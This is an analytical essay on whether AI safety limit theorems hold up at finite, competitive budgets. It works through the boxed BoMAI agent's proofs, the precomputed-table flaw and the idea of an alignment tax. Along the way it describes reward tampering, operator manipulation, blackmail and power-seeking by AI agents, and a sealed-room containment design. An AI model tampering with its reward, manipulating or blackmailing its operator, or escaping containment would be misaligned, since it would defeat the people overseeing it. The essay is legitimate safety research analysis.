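# Should safety and competitiveness be analyzed in the same regime?

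## The question and the terms it needs

A common kind of theorem in research on the safety of artificial agents shows that a learning agent (a program that acts, observes what follows and adjusts) becomes safe in a limit, such as after unboundedly many rounds of experience or with unbounded computing power. People who might build such an agent have a fixed budget, a deadline and alternatives that do similar work. The theorem matters to them only if the agent is already safe, or close to it, with an amount of experience and computing power at which it is still worth running.

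Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised this problem in early 2019 in an online thread now titled *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, where Michael Cohen had posted a draft paper for comment. The draft described BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), a theoretical agent that works with a human operator in a sealed room and maximizes only the reward it receives before the door opens. Christiano asked why anyone with a model of physics good enough for Cohen's theorem would use BoMAI. They could simulate a human and give the simulation a long time to think, which seemed to him both safer and more useful. Cohen replied that only the limit theorems require such a perfect model. In practice, he said, the agent would start with rough models that take little compute, and he expected it to far surpass human performance while still using them.

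Christiano then wrote that he was keen on asymptotic analysis, but that anyone who analyzes safety asymptotically should analyze competitiveness asymptotically too. He argued that if an algorithm becomes safe in the limit only because it has shifted into a "super uncompetitive regime", the limit is no longer a good analogy for its behavior at finite times.

Cohen agreed with the principle but denied that BoMAI was such a case. He did not think that a shift to uncompetitiveness was an "ingredient" of the agent's safety, though he added that he had discussed the matter only in a passage in the paper's conclusion. That passage remains in the finished paper, *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, where Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) concede that they can offer only informal claims about the time before the limit. They expect the agent to learn quickly that opening the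 door ends its reward, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. This is a reasonable guess about the order in which an agent would learn things, but it includes no numbers, and Christiano's worry was about how safe the agent would be, at what loss of competitiveness, and by when.

### Terms for the two claims

A *safety result* is a proved statement that an agent avoids a specified kind of harm, or a specified harmful incentive, under stated assumptions. The specification can be narrower than the everyday word used to describe it. Cohen's draft called the agent "benign". Wei Dai, another participant in the thread, objected that the agent would still manipulate the operator's mind to get maximum reward, if it could. Cohen changed the word to "unambitious". He suspected that the agent was benign for its whole lifetime, but he had formally shown only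 that it was asymptotically unambitious, so he put those two words in the title.

*Competitiveness* is how useful a system is for the resources it uses, compared with the best available alternative. In the thread, Christiano described it as "usefulness per unit computation". This leaves out other resources, such as the time people spend supervising the system, but it is good enough to start with.

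A claim about safety or competitiveness has a *regime*, the range of time, data, computing power and human help over which it applies. A theorem about an agent's millionth episode and the price of running that agent for its first hundred episodes belong to different regimes, even though both concern the same agent.

A *limit result*, or asymptotic result, describes what happens as some quantity grows without bound. A *finite-time bound* has explicit constants and holds after a stated number of steps. The difference matters in current work such as *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), which has both a limit result and a stronger theorem. Roughly, the limit result is that a trained predictor approaches an ideal Bayesian one with enough computing power, so if a guardrail built on the ideal predictor is safe enough, a guardrail built on the trained one becomes safe enough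 too. The stronger theorem extends safety to every step of training, which addresses the worry that the predictor might pass through dangerous intermediate versions on its way to the ideal. This theorem requires an additional structural assumption, and the paper advises readers who doubt that assumption to rely on the limit result instead.

(The vocabulary is not uniform. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), an "asymptotic guarantee" is an argument that high performance during training implies approximate alignment, which is a different idea from a quantity that goes to infinity.)

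The *rate of convergence* is how fast a quantity approaches its limit. It gives more information than a bare limit but less than a full finite-time bound. For example, if one agent's risk after n rounds is 1/n and another's is 1/log10(n), both risks go to zero, so both agents are "safe in the limit". The first risk falls to one in a million at n = 1,000,000. The second doesn't fall that low until n = 10^1,000,000, which is far more rounds than any agent could run in practice.

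Rates can also describe usefulness. The agent in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) can hand control to mentors, which are humans or other trusted policies that choose actions for it. The paper proves that the agent is competitive with its best mentor from all but about T^(2/3) of the first T time steps. Ignoring constant factors and a small correction to the exponent, that allows 100 exceptions in the first 1,000 steps (10%) and 10,000 in the first million (1%).

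The phrase *with probability 1* also appears in nearly every limit theorem. An event has probability 1 when the outcomes in which it doesn't happen have total probability zero, even if such outcomes exist. If a coin is tossed forever and tails has any fixed chance p above zero, then with probability 1 tails will eventually come up. An endless run of heads is conceivable but has probability zero. The number of tosses needed to be more than 99% sure of seeing tails depends on p. It is seven for a fair coin and about 4,600 if p is one in a thousand. Someone who knows only that p is above zero can't put any limit on that number, even though tails will still eventually come up with probability 1.

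Wei Dai asked Cohen for such a deadline, a concrete bound on how long BoMAI would take to become benign. Cohen pointed to an appendix and said he had not yet thought the question through very carefully.

### Bayesian agents, and what their assumptions cost

Most agents in this literature are Bayesian. A *Bayesian agent* starts with a set of hypotheses and a probability for each, then updates those probabilities by Bayes' rule as observations come in. Each hypothesis is a *world-model*, an account of how observations and rewards follow from actions. The *prior weight* of a world-model, written w, is the probability the agent gives it before seeing any data.

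Suppose an agent can press a button and has two world-models. In model A, the button always gives a reward. In model B, it gives a reward half the time, at random. Model A is true, but its prior weight is only 1%. After ten presses, all rewarded, the agent multiplies each model's prior weight by the probability that model assigned to ten rewards in a row. This gives 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 for A and 0.99 × (1/2)^10, or about 0.00097, for B. After rescaling so that the two weights add up to 1, A's weight is 91%.

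If A's prior weight is a hundred times smaller, at one in ten thousand, ten rewards bring A to only 9%, and the agent needs seventeen to pass 90%. It needs seven more observations because each reward doubles the odds on A, and a hundred is a little under two to the seventh power. The general pattern is also logarithmic. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) restates a core theorem of Bayesian prediction, under which the total prediction loss of such an agent stays below a quantity proportional to log(1/w), where w is the prior weight of the true environment.

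If A had a prior weight of zero, no number of rewards would raise it. The proofs therefore assume *realizability*, which means that the agent gives the true hypothesis a prior probability above zero, however small. *Embedded Agency* (2019) raises a basic difficulty with this assumption. Any real agent is part of the world and smaller than it, so it may be unable to hold every possibility in its prior from the start.

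Cohen and colleagues assume realizability for the boxed agent under the name "Prior Support". Their set of world-models has to be enormous to be sure of containing the truth, and they offer the set of all computable functions as an example. The agent must then simulate the entire world, along with many other candidate worlds, which makes it, in their words, "extremely intractable". The assumption that makes the theorems provable therefore also makes the agent impractical to run. This is why Christiano's worry has some force against theorems of this type in general, whether or not it applies to BoMAI. An author who relies on such a large set of hypotheses to prove safety also has to account for the computation it requires.

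The last term, *regret*, belongs to the usefulness side and is the total reward an agent loses compared with a reference policy. In the standard version, used in *Logarithmic Regret of Exploration in Average Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2025), the reference is an optimal policy that collects reward over the same number of steps as the learner. A learner has "no regret" if its expected regret grows more slowly than the number of steps T, so that the average loss per step goes to zero. This too is a limit result. Theorists mostly want to know how fast regret grows with T, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a general overview of the field, calls the main quantity of interest.

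If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a regret bound of 10√T is uninformative at T = 100, because the bound is 100 and no agent can lose more than 100 in 100 steps. At T = 10,000 the bound is 1,000, an average loss of at most 0.1 per step, and at T = 1,000,000 the average is at most 0.01. A finite-time bound can therefore be valid but uninformative until T is large. Regret also compares the two policies over the same number of steps and ignores how much computation each step takes, so an agent with very low regret may be impractical to run.

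### Two ranges that may or may not meet

A toy example shows how a safety claim and a usefulness claim can both be true yet not help a buyer. Suppose developers train an agent for n rounds and then deploy it. Suppose also that the training itself does no harm, a generous assumption that may not hold in real cases. Once deployed, the agent has a 1/n chance of causing a serious accident, and it costs 1 + n/1000 times as much as a rival system that does the same job.

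The risk goes to zero as n grows, so the agent is safe in the limit. It is also competitive when n is small, since at n = 10 it costs only 1% more than the rival. A regulator who asks for a risk of no more than one in a million needs n to be at least 1,000,000, where the agent costs 1,001 times as much as the rival. A buyer who will accept 10% extra cost needs n to be at most 100, where the risk is 1%, so no n satisfies both the regulator and the buyer.

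If the risk stays the same and the cost becomes 1 + log10(n)/100, each tenfold increase in training adds one percentage point to the cost.

| Rounds n | Risk | Cost if 1 + n/1000 | Cost if 1 + log10(n)/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 | 1.10 | 1.02 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 11 | 1.04 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,001 | 1.06 |
| 10,000,000,000 | 1 in 10 billion | 10,000,001 | 1.10 |

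At a million rounds, the agent now costs 6% more than the rival, which the buyer will accept. The buyer's range extends to ten billion rounds, so any number from a million to ten billion suits both parties.

A risk of at most δ requires n ≥ 1/δ. With the first cost function, an extra cost of at most c requires n ≤ 1000c. Both conditions can hold only if c × δ is at least 1/1000, so a buyer with c = 0.1 faces a risk of at least 1%. With the second function, the condition is c ≥ log10(1/δ)/100, and a risk of one in a million requires only c = 0.06.

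In both versions the cost grows without bound. Someone who took Christiano's advice literally and compared only the limits of risk and cost would conclude in both cases that the agent is safe and infinitely expensive in the limit. Yet the buyer can have a safe agent in one case and cannot in the other. Comparing growth rates is better but still not enough. Suppose the cost is 1 + n/1,000,000,000. It grows linearly, like the first cost function, and in the long run far faster than the logarithmic one. But because the constant is so small, it adds only a tenth of a percent at a million rounds. The more useful part of Christiano's remark is his reason for it, that a limit should be a fair analogy for finite times. Checking whether it is one requires rates, constants and the thresholds people actually hold.

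Real proofs seldom give formulas for both risk and lost usefulness in terms of the same n. Someone with a limit result therefore has to start by stating the safety and usefulness claims in the same quantities, such as episodes, computation or hours of human help. They then have to work out what the proof implies about finite times, and check whether the agent could make irreversible errors before the limit. Some proofs bound harm and human help jointly, and those are the ones to look for. Where no bound applies, they have to measure both safety and usefulness on the same system. After that, they can judge whether the two analyses match.

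## The safety claim written out: what the boxed-agent theorem proves

A safety theorem contains phrases like "for every" and "there is", and their order determines what a developer can do with the theorem. "There is a dose that cures every patient" is a much stronger claim than "for every patient there is a dose that cures them". A name like "asymptotically unambitious" doesn't show that order, so the theorem must first be written out in full. BoMAI is a good example because Cohen and colleagues published its theorem at a peer-reviewed conference in 2020, and because an earlier version of the agent had a serious fault that its limit theorem did not reveal.

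### The room, the operator and the mentor

BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step the agent prints some text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and enters a reward between 0 and 1. Each episode has a fixed number of steps. The operator can leave early by pressing a button, which ends the episode before the door opens and gives the agent zero reward for the remaining steps. The agent picks its actions to maximize reward in the current episode only, which is the "myopic" part of its name.

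These rules remove the usual motive for seeking power. A sufficiently capable ordinary reward-maximizing agent could gain by seizing control of whatever supplies its reward. BoMAI can affect the outside world only through an operator who has left the room, and by then the episode's rewards are final.

The theorem assumes that the room leaks no information and that nobody has tampered with the computer. In an appendix, Cohen and colleagues sketch a room that they think a nation or a large company could afford. The operator sits in a glass box, surrounded by a near-vacuum, a concrete box, another near-vacuum and a second concrete box with a Faraday cage around it. He types by blocking laser beams. If the pressure rises in either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole setup. One participant in the *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* thread called the engineering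 of a similar design "pretty thorough" but still would not trust it with a superintelligent system, which might understand physics better than the people who built the box.

A second person, the mentor, sometimes takes over for a whole episode and chooses the agent's actions. The probability of this is a constant η times the information the agent expects to gain about the world and about how the mentor behaves, with the probability capped at 1.

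In all other episodes the agent plans alone. It picks the world-model that is most probable given everything observed so far, then finds the plan with the highest expected reward in that model. This is called *MAP (maximum a posteriori) prediction*, and it helps the safety proof, which has to cover only one model per episode. Under MAP prediction, a bad model affects the plan only if it is the most probable model. Cohen said in the thread that if the agent instead averaged over all the models, bad models that together had a tenth or even a fiftieth of the total probability could probably control its behavior.

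### Limited exploration and human-level reward

Two of the paper's theorems concern how much help the agent needs and how well it performs. Both assume Prior Support, which means that the true world and the true mentor each have a prior weight above zero.

Let p_i be the chance that the mentor controls episode i. By the Limited Exploration theorem, the expected sum of p_i² over all episodes is finite. The chance p_i is at most η times the information that the agent would gain from a mentor episode. Since a mentor episode happens with chance p_i, the agent gains at least p_i²/η of information on average from episode i. The total information it can expect to gain is at most the entropy of its prior, Ent(w), which is finite, so the expected sum of p_i² is at most η·Ent(w).

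That inequality holds on average over all the worlds and mentors the agent considers possible. A bound for the actual world and the actual mentor requires dividing by the prior weight of that one combination, which gives

η·Ent(w) / (w(mentor)·w(truth)).

This bound is explicit and holds after any number of episodes. But suppose the mentor and the truth each have a prior weight of 2^-100, as they might if each took 100 bits to specify. Dividing by both weights multiplies η·Ent(w) by 2^200, or about 10^60. If η·Ent(w) were 1, the bound would allow the mentor to control all of the first 10^60 episodes. The agent might need far less help than that, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

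A bound on the sum of squares is also weaker than a bound on the expected number of mentor episodes. If p_i were 1/i, the squares would add up to about 1.64, but the expected number of mentor episodes would grow without limit, though slowly.

The Human-Level Intelligence theorem compares the agent's expected reward in an episode with what the mentor would get in the same position. For any margin above zero, the agent falls short of the mentor by more than that margin in only finitely many episodes, with probability 1. This theorem also does not specify when the last such episode occurs.

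### A world-model that makes tampering pay

The sealed-room argument shows that plans to affect the world outside the room are in fact useless to the agent. But the agent acts on a world-model it has to learn, so these plans must also be useless under that model. Good predictions alone don't guarantee this.

Suppose one world-model defines reward as the number the operator enters, and another defines it as the number that ends up stored in the computer's memory. The two numbers are the same as long as nobody has tampered with the memory, so ordinary experience fits both models equally well. But an agent would behave very differently under each. Under the stored-number model, its best plan might be to trick the operator into starting something that, after he leaves, eventually overwrites the memory with maximum rewards. An early version of the paper describes such a model, which simulates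 the world until a year after each step and then reads the stored reward. Cohen said in the thread that it took him months to notice it.

The paper calls a world-model *benign* if the rewards it predicts match a feature of the real world that does not depend on outside events caused by the agent's actions in the same episode. The operator's entry is such a feature, but the later contents of the memory are not, because the agent could influence them through the outside world.

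Experience can't separate the two kinds of model, so the prior has to separate them. Each world-model in the paper is a Turing machine, an idealized computer with a finite program and tapes of memory cells. It has two working tapes. During an episode, the machine can use only the first, which has a limited number of cells, ℓ. The second is unlimited, but the machine can use it only between episodes. The prior multiplies a model's weight by a constant β, between 0 and 1, once for each of the ℓ cells.

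A benign model can keep the outside world frozen during an episode and update it afterwards, using the unlimited tape. A model in which tampering increases reward must compute the outside consequences of the agent's actions during the episode, because the rewards it outputs then depend on them. It therefore needs space for the outside world on the limited tape. At β = 0.5, every ten extra cells make the model's prior weight about a thousand times smaller.

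### The theorem and its proof

With its quantifiers in order, the Eventual Benignity theorem reads:

For every failure probability δ above zero, there is a threshold for β. If β is below that threshold, then with probability at least 1 − δ there is an episode i0 after which the agent's most probable world-model is benign in every episode.

An agent that plans with a benign model has nothing to gain from influencing the outside world, which is what "unambitious" means in the paper.

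The proof starts from Hutter's 2009 result that MAP predictions converge to the truth if the truth has a positive prior weight. So for any fixed ε, with probability 1, there is an episode after which the most probable model is always ε-accurate for the agent's actual behavior. ε-accuracy requires the model's probability for any event in the agent's entire future to be within ε of the true probability, so even small errors disqualify a model if they keep adding up.

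Lemma 1 shows that, with a probability that approaches 1 as β approaches zero, the most probable model from some point on never uses more memory than the true one. The proof combines all the models that use more memory than the true model into one weighted average. Suppose the true model has more than c times the prior weight of all these models together. For one of them to become the most probable, the observations must be more than c times as probable under the average as under the true model. This seldom happens, because the true model generates the observations. If someone tosses a fair coin forever, the chance that some fixed rival hypothesis keeps fitting the record a thousand times better than fairness does is at most one in a thousand. In the same way, the chance that memory-heavy models keep being the most probable is below 1/c. Lowering β shrinks their combined prior weight relative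 to the true model's, so c can be as large as one likes.

The link between memory and ambition is an assumption called Space Requirements. Under this assumption, for small enough ε, every ε-accurate model that is not benign uses more memory than the true model.

Suppose that the accuracy result and the memory result both hold in some history, and that in an episode after both have taken effect, the most probable model is not benign. That model is ε-accurate, so by the assumption it uses more memory than the truth, which contradicts Lemma 1. The most probable model is therefore always benign once both results have taken effect. The probability of such a history approaches 1 as β approaches zero, which proves the theorem.

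### How much weight the memory assumption can bear

The accuracy result and the lemma are general facts about Bayesian prediction. Only the Space Requirements Assumption is specific to ambition, so the safety claim is no more credible than that assumption.

The intuition behind the assumption is that modeling a room and the world outside takes more memory than modeling just the room. But the room contains an operator who thinks about the world outside. Participants in the thread raised this objection to the first version of the agent, whose prior penalized running time. They argued that because the operator imagines what will happen after he leaves, simulating the outside future may help even a benign model, and a dangerous model would then waste little time by doing the same. Cohen answered that the overlap would not be perfect, because the operator does not imagine everything outside that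 matters for accurate prediction. Both arguments also apply to memory. Cohen's answer is plausible for most models one can think of, but the assumption has to hold for every accurate model that isn't benign, including ones nobody has thought of.

Cohen and colleagues also looked for evidence on the leaderboard of OpenAI Gym, a collection of standard tasks for learning agents, such as balancing a pole or landing a simulated spacecraft. For each of the ten tasks with suitable data, they picked the agent with the smallest neural network, measured by its widest hidden layer, among those that scored above the median. They compared that width, their stand-in for memory, with the number of variables that describe the task's state. The widths rise from 20 units for a task with two variables, and 8 for one with three, to 400 and 1,600 for two tasks with 24.

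This evidence is weak, and the paper presents it as preliminary. It tests only the looser idea that larger environments need larger models. People often choose layer widths by habit, so the smallest network on a leaderboard may be far bigger than the task requires. The networks for the two 24-variable tasks differ fourfold in width, which the number of variables can't explain. At least five of the ten agents used methods such as deep Q-learning, which learn what actions are worth without learning to predict the environment, so their networks are not world-models. The paper suggests a better test, comparing an environment with one that strictly contains it, but reports finding no existing data of that kind. Even that test would reveal little about the smallest possible model of a room with a person in it.

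### What the order of the quantifiers leaves open

In the theorem, "there is an episode i0" comes after "with probability at least 1 − δ", so i0 can differ between possible histories and nobody can determine it in advance. The theorem implies that some fixed number of episodes is enough if one accepts a slightly larger failure probability, but that number depends on the true world, and the proof gives no way to calculate it.

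The delay comes from the accuracy half of the proof. A standard result, Ville's inequality, strengthens the memory half: the chance that the observations *ever* favor the lump by a factor of c is also at most 1/c, so with high probability heavy models stay off the top from the first episode. The date at which the most probable model becomes ε-accurate has no such bound. Nor does anyone know how small ε has to be, since the assumption covers only "sufficiently small" values. (Whether the agent is safe in the meantime for the same reasons as in the limit is a separate question.)

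β is chosen before the run, and the limit β → 0 is taken outside the limit over episodes. A real agent has one fixed β, for which the theorem leaves some chance that the agent never settles on benign models. The proof of Lemma 1 bounds that chance. Suppose a model's prior weight is proportional to q × β^ℓ, where q depends only on its program and all the q's add up to 1. Then the true model outweighs all heavier models combined by a factor of q(1 − β)/β, where q is now the true program's share, so the failure probability is at most β/(q(1 − β)). If q is 2^-100, getting this below 1% takes a β of about 8 × 10^-33. At β = 0.5 or 0.9 the bound is above 1, so it guarantees nothing.

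A very small β penalizes the true model too, so that model can take longer to overtake a cruder one. Suppose the true model needs a million more cells than a cruder model, the two otherwise have equal prior weight, and the true model predicts better by 0.01 nats per episode. (A nat is a unit of log-probability. A gain of 0.01 nats multiplies the odds by about 1.01.) The true model starts 1,000,000 × ln(1/β) nats behind and gains 0.01 nats per episode, so it overtakes the cruder model after 100,000,000 × ln(1/β) episodes.

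| β | Episodes until the true model overtakes | Failure bound from Lemma 1, if q = 2^-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10.5 million | none |
| 0.5 | 69 million | none |
| 8 × 10^-33 | 7.4 billion | 1% |

At one hour per episode, around the clock, 10.5 million episodes take about 1,200 years. The stricter the safety setting, the longer the agent has to use the cruder model. That model may well be benign and useful, but its errors keep adding up, so it is not ε-accurate in the sense of the proof. The theorem therefore doesn't apply while the agent is using it.

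A stricter memory penalty also loosens the bound on human help, because w(truth) includes that penalty. At β = 0.5, any true model with more than about 100 cells has a prior weight below 2^-100. A model of a room with a person in it would surely need many more cells, so the factor of 10^60 was generous.

Wei Dai noticed that the first version applies the penalty only once, while evidence accumulates with every episode, so at any fixed β above zero the agent converges on the most accurate model anyway. He therefore doubted that a small β could make much difference to safety in the long run. Cohen replied that β only has to break ties between equally accurate models, so that a dangerous one isn't favored for having a shorter description. He also pointed out that a single β works for all the infinitely many models at once.

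Finally, "benign" covers only what the agent stands to gain outside the room. The authors note that the agent could still blackmail the operator by threatening outside damage unless it gets high rewards. They don't consider this extremely dangerous, because the agent could carry out the threat only through the operator, who could leave and do nothing. This argument is informal, and the theorem doesn't cover blackmail.

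### The first prior, and how it failed before the limit

The draft Cohen posted in 2019 used a different prior, which multiplied a model's weight by β for each step of computation it could use per episode. A dangerous model would have to simulate extra events outside the box, which takes more computation, so it would get less weight than a benign one. This version also had a limit theorem.

Christiano found that the penalty did nothing at finite times. The prior penalized a world-model's running time and the length of the shortest description of its program, but not the time needed to produce the program from that description. A model could therefore contain an astronomically large table of precomputed predictions, covering every possible sequence of actions and observations in the first N episodes. Its description could still be short, consisting of the laws of physics, the instruction to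 precompute, and the number N. Looking up an answer takes almost no time, so the model would incur almost no penalty for running time.

He estimated that an honest simulation needs at least 10^15 steps per episode. With β below 0.999, the penalty shrinks its weight by a factor of at least e^(10^12). The table beats it until describing the table takes about a trillion bits more than describing the simulation. The only part of the description that has to grow is N, and some enormous numbers have very short descriptions. A trillion bits run out only when N exceeds BB(10^12), where BB is the *busy-beaver function*. Roughly, BB(n) is the largest number that a program of n bits can produce before it halts. It grows faster than any function a computer can calculate. (In a common variant, which counts the steps of a machine with n states, BB(5) is already 47,176,870.)

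Until then, the time penalty could not favor benign models over dangerous ones, since both could use tables. Christiano pointed out that the agent would have become "incredibly smart" long before the penalty had any effect, so he thought models containing simulated planners with their own goals would probably take control of the agent at some finite time. Cohen recalled considering precomputation but not noticing how bad the problem was before the limit. He conceded the point and put the chance of such a takeover at one in five, which he called very high for practical purposes. The limit theorem was unaffected, because every table eventually runs out.

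Cohen revised the prior twice. In May 2019 he replaced description length with the number of states in the machine's program, which penalizes a table more the longer it is. The version published in 2020 penalizes memory instead of time. It also drops the original room's awkward antechamber, where the operator had to take an amnesia-inducing drug with some probability before leaving. The drug was meant to make dangerous models waste time simulating futures that didn't happen. The Space Requirements Assumption replaces two of the old assumptions.

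The 2020 paper specifies the factor β^ℓ in the prior but not how the rest of the weight depends on the program, because the limit theorem holds either way. If the rest again depended on description length, the table trick would return, since a program could store the table in its own states without using any memory cells. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) specifies the missing part. Its prior divides a model's weight by the number of machines with equally many states, a number that grows exponentially, and counts each doubling of the states as one more memory cell. A long table now lowers a model's weight whether the model stores it in states or in memory cells.

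The change also weakened an argument about competitiveness. Cohen had told Christiano that the agent would start with rough models that take little computing power, but this depended on the time penalty. The memory prior does not penalize time, and a machine with only a few hundred cells can run for longer than the age of the universe before it repeats itself.

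## The usefulness claim written in the same quantities

BoMAI's usefulness theorem compares the agent's reward with a human mentor's, but a buyer compares what the agent does for its cost with what other systems do for theirs. Connecting the two comparisons requires stating what usefulness means, what the agent costs, and which people or systems could do the job instead.

### What counts as competitive

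Christiano's definition in the *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* thread is usefulness per unit of computation, a ratio that doesn't show how useful a system is in total. Suppose one system does 100 units of work using 10 units of computation, and another does 10,000 units of work using 2,000. The smaller system has twice the ratio, but it is useless to a buyer whose task only the larger one can handle. The ratio therefore needs to be given together with an absolute level of usefulness.

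Christiano's earlier essay *Directions and desiderata for AI control* treats the subject more broadly. Under the heading *Desiderata for AI alignment*, he points out that anyone can avoid building an unsafe AI by building a spreadsheet instead, so the only question is how much they have to sacrifice. Ideally they would sacrifice nothing, and the safe system would be as capable and efficient as the best one anybody could build by any means. His precise criterion is a little weaker, and counts a method as a success if the extra resources it needs grow sublinearly, meaning that the share of resources spent on alignment research and running overhead falls toward zero as AI systems become more powerful.

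This is also a limit claim, but the power of the systems grows instead of the number of episodes. It can mislead in the same way. If a system costs C without safety measures and the measures add 1,000 × √C, the extra cost is sublinear in C. But at C = 10,000 the measures cost ten times as much as the system, and they don't fall to 10% of its cost until C reaches 100 million.

Christiano wants competitive methods mainly because nobody can safely adopt an uncompetitive one alone. If controlling an AI system makes it less efficient, then by default the most efficient systems will come from whoever accepts the largest risk of catastrophe. Regulation could prevent this within one country, though with difficulty. Preventing it between countries would take coordination, since a cautious country could fall behind a reckless one. He expects society to accept some loss of efficiency, but a larger loss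 would make coordination harder.

He also argues that people can easily tell whether a method is plausibly competitive, but not how uncompetitive an uncompetitive one will be. That is a good reason for researchers to aim for competitive methods, but someone who already has a theorem should still estimate how uncompetitive their method is.

People can disagree about how strict the standard should be. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses "fully competitive safety" to mean the ability to keep up with extremely incautious actors, but his definition of a solution does not require it. The strictness of the standard affects whether the comparison is with the most reckless developer's system or the best system a careful buyer would consider.

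### The alignment tax

The sacrifice is usually called the *alignment tax*, or safety tax. Wiktionary traces the phrase to an August 2019 talk in which Christiano credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* page defines it as the extra cost of ensuring that an AI system is aligned, relative to the cost of an unaligned alternative, whether in money, developer time, computation or lost performance. Writing on the Alignment Forum, markovial and Dakara describe the extremes of no tax, where nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned system, and the maximum tax, where alignment destroys all of the system's performance.

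How large a tax looks can depend on the unit used to measure it. Suppose performance grows as computation raised to the power b, and a safety measure reduces performance by 10%. If b is 0.5, the developer can make up the loss with 23% more computation. If b is 0.1, the developer needs 187% more. Two papers that each report a "10% tax" may therefore be describing safety measures that require very different amounts of extra computation.

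*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) is rare in writing both safety and performance as functions of computation. In its model, developers race to build a new AI system, and each buys computation and divides it between performance and safety. A developer's performance p is proportional to X_p^b, where X_p is the computation it uses for performance. Its chance of winning is its share of everyone's total performance. The odds that it avoids a disaster are proportional to X_s^a × p^(−θ), where X_s is the computation it uses for safety. The exponent θ represents the tax. The larger θ is, the more each gain in performance reduces safety.

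With a = b = 0.5, a developer that moves half of its performance budget to safety loses 29% of its performance, and its chance of beating a previously equal rival drops from 50% to 41%. If it instead quadruples both budgets, its performance doubles and its odds of avoiding disaster are multiplied by 2^(1−θ). Those odds improve by 41% at θ = 0.5 but halve at θ = 2. Determining whether more computation makes the developer safer therefore requires both the safety formula and the performance formula.

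The model's exponents are its weak point. Jensen and colleagues cite many experiments in which performance follows a power law in computation, but say far less research exists on how safety scales. The model shows how to state safety and performance together, but real values for a and θ would have to come from elsewhere.

### The cost of making a system and the value of having it

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, calls competitiveness "a bit of a murky concept" and splits it in two. *Training competitiveness* is whether a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use the training method without losing that lead. *Performance competitiveness* is whether the finished system would do what people want advanced AI to do, such as fill the economic roles they intend for it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) calls much the same pair "implementation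 competitiveness" and "performance competitiveness".

A very capable system can still be expensive to train. One of the eleven proposals trains agents by reinforcement learning in a complex environment that rewards honesty and cooperation. Such an agent might be very capable, but it has to gather its own data through slow interaction with the environment, so training it could cost far more than training a language model.

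Another proposal, imitative amplification, shows how the split helps identify the regime of each analysis. A model learns to imitate a person who can consult the model, and the cycle repeats. With infinite data, model size and training time, the process leads to an enormous tree of people consulting one another. Hubinger analyzes both the safety of the training objective and the performance of the result in this regime, by asking what the tree would do. Performance will suffer, for instance, if some problems need flashes of insight that such a tree can't reproduce. Training competitiveness belongs to a different regime, because it depends on how efficiently a real model learns from a finite amount of data.

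### What BoMAI's usefulness theorem compares

BoMAI has a similar mismatch, though not in time, since its two main theorems both describe the same agent as the number of episodes grows without bound.

Both theorems also assume unlimited computing power. Unlike time, it does not grow with the episodes, because the agent has all it needs from the first one. The theorems therefore do not establish what happens with a large but finite amount, or how fast the agent's behavior would approach the ideal as that amount increased.

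The theoretical agent therefore cannot compete with anything a buyer could run. It might be fairer to measure its alignment tax against AIXI, Hutter's idealized agent, which considers every computable world-model and plans to maximize reward over its whole future. AIXI is just as impractical, and Cohen and colleagues argue that it would eventually seek arbitrary power to control its own reward. Relative to AIXI, the tax consists of the sealed room, the human staff, the memory penalty and the loss of any plan longer than an episode. This tax is real but finite. If practical versions of both agents existed, the difference between them might be similar, but nobody has shown that it would be.

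The usefulness claim compares the agent with the mentor because of how the proof works. Suppose the agent's model predicts the reward of an episode to within e, both for the agent's own plan and for what the mentor would do. The agent chooses the plan with the highest predicted reward, so its predicted reward is at least as high as the mentor's. Its true reward is therefore at most 2e below the mentor's, and this shortfall shrinks to zero as e does.

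The agent can predict the mentor accurately only because it sometimes lets the mentor take over. The proof doesn't require the mentor to be human, so a rival AI could be the comparator if it took over those episodes instead. Cohen said in the thread that the agent will eventually do at least as well as whatever policy explores for it. But he also said that the "smarter" exploration policies he had considered were unsafe, because they would have to try killing everyone in case it turned out to be a cheat code. A stronger comparator therefore strengthens the usefulness theorem but also puts a more dangerous policy in charge of some episodes.

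A human comparator also stays at the same level, while rival systems improve during the many episodes the agent may need to catch up with its mentor. Cohen and colleagues expect the agent to become "vastly superhuman", since no person learns nearly everything their observations could teach them. They suggest that, given enough data about cancer, it could propose groundbreaking research even if the mentor knew little about the disease. This is speculation, separate from the theorem.

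The mentor's chance of taking over eventually falls to zero, and many copies of the agent could in principle share one mentor. Once the agent performs well enough, its owners could dismiss the mentor, but they would then lose any guarantee of further improvement. The operator, however, still has to sit in the room and enter rewards in every episode for any task that a machine can't score automatically.

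### Why not simulate a person?

Christiano first challenged BoMAI by proposing to simulate a human instead. Cohen defended rough models by pointing out that people reach human-level performance with very rough simulations of one another, and concluded that BoMAI would be much more competitive than a simulated human. Christiano replied that this surely depended on how long the human had to think.

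Cohen and Christiano were talking about two different regimes. With unlimited computing power, the theorem applies, but Christiano's alternative also works, because the simulated person can have a million years if necessary. With rough models and limited computing power, a faithful simulation of a person is out of reach, so Cohen may well be right that the agent would beat Christiano's alternative, but the theorem no longer applies to that agent. Cohen can't combine the ideal agent's safety with the rough agent's computing requirements in one argument without showing that the rough agent is safe too.

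### A search through every plan

Christiano next asked about planning. The agent finds the best plan by comparing every possible sequence of actions, which by his estimate takes 2^(episode length) evaluations of its world-model. He asked whether the result would be smarter than a group of 2^(episode length) humans, and bet that it would not. The humans could match the agent by running the same brute-force search, but they would probably think of something better.

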